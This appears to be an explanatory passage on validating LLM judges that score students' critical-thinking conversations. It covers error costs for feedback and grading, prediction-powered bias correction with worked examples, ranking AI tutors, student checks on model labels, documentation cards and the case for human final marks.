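Agreement with raters who read the same transcript mainly supports the scoring inference. Kane advises writing out the whole argument, then testing its most doubtful assumptions first. He warned that without such a plan, researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get and treat it as a complete answer.

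Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the approach treats two separate jobs as one, showing what a score means and justifying what people do with it. A school might show that a score measures reasoning well and still be wrong to sort pupils into classes by it. Cizek's distinction is useful, but the school would have to do both jobs anyway. *The interpretation-use argument* notes another complaint, that the approach is too flexible to be practical. Starting from a specific use makes it more manageable.

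### Feedback to a learner

The most harmful error in feedback is a comment that misdirects the learner. If Maya gets a comment about finding more evidence when her weakness is accepting the first explanation she hears, she will practise the wrong skill. Undeserved praise may be worse, because she has no reason to question it. A score half a level too low does less damage, because no decision depends on the exact level.

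Agreement on total scores is weak evidence for using a judge's comments as feedback to students. Teachers can instead read a sample of comments next to the messages they refer to, and count how many are both true and about the most important weakness. An experiment that gives some students the judge's comments and others general advice would provide stronger evidence. Raters who don't know which students got the comments would then score a later discussion that the students hold without help.

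### A grade with consequences

When the scores are used for grades, the worst error is failing a student who reasons well enough to pass. Cook and Hatala say that higher-stakes assessments need more and better evidence. For grading, the school needs to know how often the judge makes this error at the actual pass mark. Several raters should score the transcripts near that mark, because one rater's score is too noisy to settle a close case.

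The school also needs the error rate for each group of students, because the rate can be much higher for one group even when the overall rate seems acceptable. For example, if a fifth of the students are second-language writers, wrongly failing 4% of all students could mean wrongly failing 12% of the second-language writers and 2% of the others.

One conversation is rarely enough for a grade. If scores from single conversations on different topics have a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.8 for the average of four such scores. Scoring the same conversation four times doesn't raise reliability as much, because all four scores still depend on how much the student knows about that one topic.

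### An outcome measure in an experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, half the students practise with an AI tutor for a term and the other half don't. Every student then discusses the same new question with the same chatbot, and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 5. The average is 3.4 for students who had the tutor and 3.0 for those who didn't, so the tutor seems to have raised scores by 0.4.

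The most harmful errors here are larger in one group than the other, like the attribution errors that varied with the type of tutor. Students who used the tutor may have picked up phrases such as "an alternative explanation", and the judge may give higher scores for these phrases even when there is little reasoning behind them.

To check, the researchers have people rate a random sample of transcripts from each group without knowing which group each one came from. They subtract the judge's score from the human score for each rated transcript, and add the average difference to the judge's mean for the whole group:

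corrected mean = judge's mean for all transcripts + average of (human score − judge's score) in the rated sample

Suppose the judge turns out to be too high by 0.30 in the group with the tutor and by 0.05 in the other.

| | With tutor | Without tutor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean | 3.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Average human score minus judge's score | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Corrected mean | 3.10 | 2.95 | 0.15 |

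More than half of the apparent benefit came from the judge's error. Each group needs its own correction, because with groups of equal size, a single correction for all the students would lower both means by 0.175 and leave the difference at 0.40.

Mozer and Miratrix (2023) developed this method in *More power to you* for randomised trials that measure their outcome from students' writing. Statisticians call the general idea prediction-powered inference. The method can use the current judge, provided that researchers estimate how wrong its scores are.

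The correction carries over any flaw in the human ratings, because it moves the judge's mean to where the raters would have put it. If the raters also reward the tutor's phrases and score that group 0.15 too high, the tutor's true benefit is zero. Mozer and Miratrix say that their method removes the machine's bias but not the human coders'. The method also corrects only averages. Lowering every tutored student's score by 0.30 would fix the group's mean, but any student the judge had misread would still have the wrong score, so the method doesn't make a judge fit for grading.

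### When the judge saves human ratings

For one group, the variance of the corrected mean is

Var(H) ÷ N + (1 − n ÷ N) × Var(H − J) ÷ n

H is the human score, J is the judge's score, N is the number of transcripts and n is the number that people rate. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated every transcript. The second is the cost of rating only some of them. A constant error adds nothing to Var(H − J), so a judge that is always exactly one point too high is as useful as a perfect one. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar formula for yes-or-no verdicts when the human-rated texts are a separate set.)

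Suppose each group in the experiment has 500 transcripts and people rate 100 of them. The human and judge scores each have a variance of 0.64 and correlate at 0.75, so Var(H − J) is 0.32. The variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of the two groups' variances. In the table, the difference from human ratings alone is also assumed to be 0.15.

| Scores used | Difference | 95% interval |
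|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Human ratings only | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Judge with correction | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.32 |

The judge's scores give the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the corrected estimate. After the correction, the researchers can't yet rule out that the tutor had no effect.

Compared with using the human ratings alone, the correction multiplies the variance by

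1 − R² × (1 − n ÷ N), where R² = 1 − Var(H − J) ÷ Var(H)

In this example, the variance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 times what it would be with human ratings alone, so 100 human ratings per group give an estimate as precise as about 167 would without the judge. The gain is smaller when people have already rated most of the transcripts. If the judge's scores match the human ratings poorly enough, R² is negative and including them makes the estimate less precise. When the two sets of scores are equally spread out, this happens at correlations below 0.5.

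Newer versions of the method avoid this loss, at least in large samples, by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how useful they are. With the best weight, R² becomes the squared correlation between judge and raters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a judge is worth including when R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. These thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.63 and 0.45.

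In the Microsoft experiment with the writing tool, the correlation was 0.662. If the 107 human-rated briefs were a random sample, the judge's scores for all 594 briefs would have improved precision about as much as 60 extra human ratings, a modest gain. For yes-or-no verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge is more precise than human ratings alone only under some conditions.

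Researchers have to choose the transcripts they rate at random. If they pick the ones that look odd, the correction will fit odd transcripts rather than the whole set. They also can't reuse ratings that helped them choose the prompt, because the judge will probably look better on those transcripts than on new ones. Mozer and Miratrix deal with this reuse problem by splitting the documents into five parts and predicting the scores in each part with a model trained only on the other four.

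Arawjo's simulations suggest that researchers need the correction even when their judge agrees closely with raters, although they often skip it for that reason. On five-level scales, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended level only above 0.99. This is probably because, when a judge has little random error, even a small bias in one group looks statistically significant.

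Arawjo built corrected versions of nine common statistical tests. The corrected tests' false-positive rates stayed close to the intended level in about 2,000 simulated scenarios per test. The accompanying software, evalstats, gives no results when fewer than 15 items have human ratings.

### A ranking of AI tutors

When developers rank AI tutors, the most harmful error is a consistent bias in the model's scores toward one tutor's style, such as its long replies. Developers can detect this bias by having people rate a random sample of each tutor's conversations, and can then correct each tutor's average score separately.

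*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to search, where people rate single documents but the score covers all the results for a query. Evaluations of tutors may have a similar mismatch if raters label single turns but developers want a score for whole conversations.

Comparing more tutors also makes a false difference more likely. DeShong and colleagues compared six versions, which makes 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference at the usual 5% significance level would be 54%. Arawjo's software adjusts for the number of comparisons and groups together versions that don't differ significantly.

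A ranking of tutors by model scores can match the human raters' ranking perfectly and still favour the wrong tutor. A tutor that hints heavily may produce impressive conversations but leave students unable to find a flaw without its help. To check for this, developers can randomly assign students to tutors and later test them with no tutor present. If the ranking by test results differs from the ranking by model scores, the test results are the better guide to what the students learned.

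### Evidence from outside the transcript

Raters can share a judge's mistakes because they read the same words, so it helps to compare the scores with something else, such as an established test of reasoning. If the conversation score has a reliability of 0.6 and the test has 0.8, their correlation can be at most about 0.69 by the ceiling formula, and 0.5 would be respectable. But if the score correlates at 0.55 with a vocabulary test, it may mostly measure language. The established test also has to measure the right thing. The questionnaire used with MASA, for example, measures dispositions, not skill.

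Data on later performance is harder to collect but more convincing. A school could check whether autumn scores predict which students spot an unreliable source in the spring, after allowing for their reading level. The outcome should be something that good writing can't improve, such as choosing which of two studies better supports a claim. Otherwise, a score that measures only fluency could predict later marks from teachers who reward fluency.

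Scores should also respond to teaching. If a teacher trains a random half of a class to look for rival explanations, that half should gain on the row for evaluating evidence and hardly at all on unrelated rows. (An edit test checks something similar at lower cost, by changing the text instead of the student.)

In the Texas classroom study, Vicuna's turn-by-turn scores showed a coaching effect of only 0.13, compared with 1.29 in the human scores. Vicuna's scores were about 59% as spread out as the human ones, which alone would have reduced the effect to about 0.76. The rest of the gap came from chance or from Vicuna's failure to detect the improvement.

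### Asking the speakers what they meant

A student may know what they intended, which a judge or rater has to infer. For *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label sentences from group work in an eighth-grade maths class, using labels such as "claim", "question" and "off-task". Four students then reviewed excerpts of their own conversations and said whether they agreed with the labels.

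They rejected 21 of the 121 labels in the study's table. Fifteen of these were "claim" or "off-task". The model labelled one boy's "Sixty. Seventy." as a claim, but he said he was only counting. It labelled his remark "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason" as both a claim and a disagreement. He said it was a guess, and asked why the scheme had no label for guesses.

That question exposes a fault that agreement with expert labels would not reveal. If the scheme has no label for a guess, the model and the experts can agree perfectly and both be wrong about what the student was doing. Recognizing a guess matters for critical thinking because a student who offers it as a guess is matching his confidence to his evidence.

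Students are most useful for settling what they meant in a conversation, while other people still have to decide whether the argument was sound. One girl objected when the model labelled "Math pisses me off" as off-task, because she was talking about maths. Whether the remark counts as on-task depends on the purpose of the label. Students can also misremember a conversation or credit themselves with an objection they never considered. Four students are too few to show how often such errors occur.

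The study by Santos-Deonizio and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about low scores. It describes a quiet boy who worked diligently on paper and a talkative one. From the transcripts alone, the two would seem to be opposites in how engaged they were.

### Documenting a judge and replacing it

A school that adopts another school's LLM judge needs to know what the evidence for it covered. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards* (short for "LLM as judge"), propose recording this on five cards with 45 questions. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial versions, the final set-up and the evaluation. The questions include whether anyone should measure the concept at all, what the criteria miss, and what harm a wrong result could do.

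The context card for Maya's judge might state that the judge scores practice chats by 14-year-olds and that nobody has tested it for grading. The criteria card might state that no row covers whether a student's confidence fits the evidence. A school planning to use the judge for final marks could then see that it needs new evidence.

The trial stage should include difficult cases as well as a random sample. For critical thinking, these could include bad arguments written fluently and good arguments with spelling mistakes. Chehbouni and colleagues designed the cards around summarising text, labelling data and making models safer, and they caution that the questions may not suit every other use. They also don't test whether filling in the cards leads to better judges. If a card records that nobody has checked the scores against later performance, that check still needs to be done.

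One question is how often users will re-evaluate the judge, since companies can change or withdraw a model without notice. Rescoring a fixed set of texts, as Sunkavalli recommends, shows whether the average score has changed. If people have rated those texts, a school can also check the spread of scores, the agreement on each row, the share of turns with no evidence and the decisions near the pass mark. It should also repeat the edit tests, because two models with the same average score can respond to different features of the text.

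When researchers switch to a new scoring model, they have to recalculate any bias correction, because the old one was based on the old model's errors. They can reuse the human ratings, which don't depend on the model, unless they used them to tune the new prompt. In an experiment, one model should score every transcript. If the old model scores the students without a tutor and the new model scores those with one, the change of model will look like an effect of the tutor.

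### Whether people should set the final mark

The OpRaise team, whose combined models often missed the official degree class, wants people to set final marks. Mozer and Miratrix also think that removing human coders isn't yet practical in most educational settings, because an inaccurate or biased model could seriously harm individual students.

The argument for scoring without people is that human marking is expensive and inconsistent. Markers tire, and their standards drift over a long pile of scripts. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues quote papers that describe GPT-4 as cheaper than crowd workers and ChatGPT as possibly better than them at labelling text. Crowd workers do small online tasks for pay, so these comparisons are weak evidence about teachers. But using a model does save money when there are thousands of judgments to make, as in DeShong and colleagues'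 comparison of coaches.

Inconsistency among human markers is a weaker argument for using a language-model judge to grade students than it seems. If human marks are too unreliable for grading students, they are also poor evidence that a judge grades them correctly. Averaging also reduces random errors but not consistent biases. If human markers make independent random errors of about eight marks per essay, the typical error in a student's average over 16 essays is about two marks. A judge that takes off four marks for informal writing lowers an informal writer's average by four, however many essays she submits. Human markers have consistent biases too, but several of them usually mark a student's work over a degree, whereas one judge could mark all of it.

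For practice feedback, teachers can reasonably check a sample of chats instead of every one. No published evidence yet justifies leaving people out of scoring critical thinking in conversation when the grade decides whether a student passes. Having a teacher approve the model's mark isn't enough, because a busy teacher who sees that mark first may simply accept it. For transcripts near the pass mark, the teacher should decide on a mark before seeing the model's.
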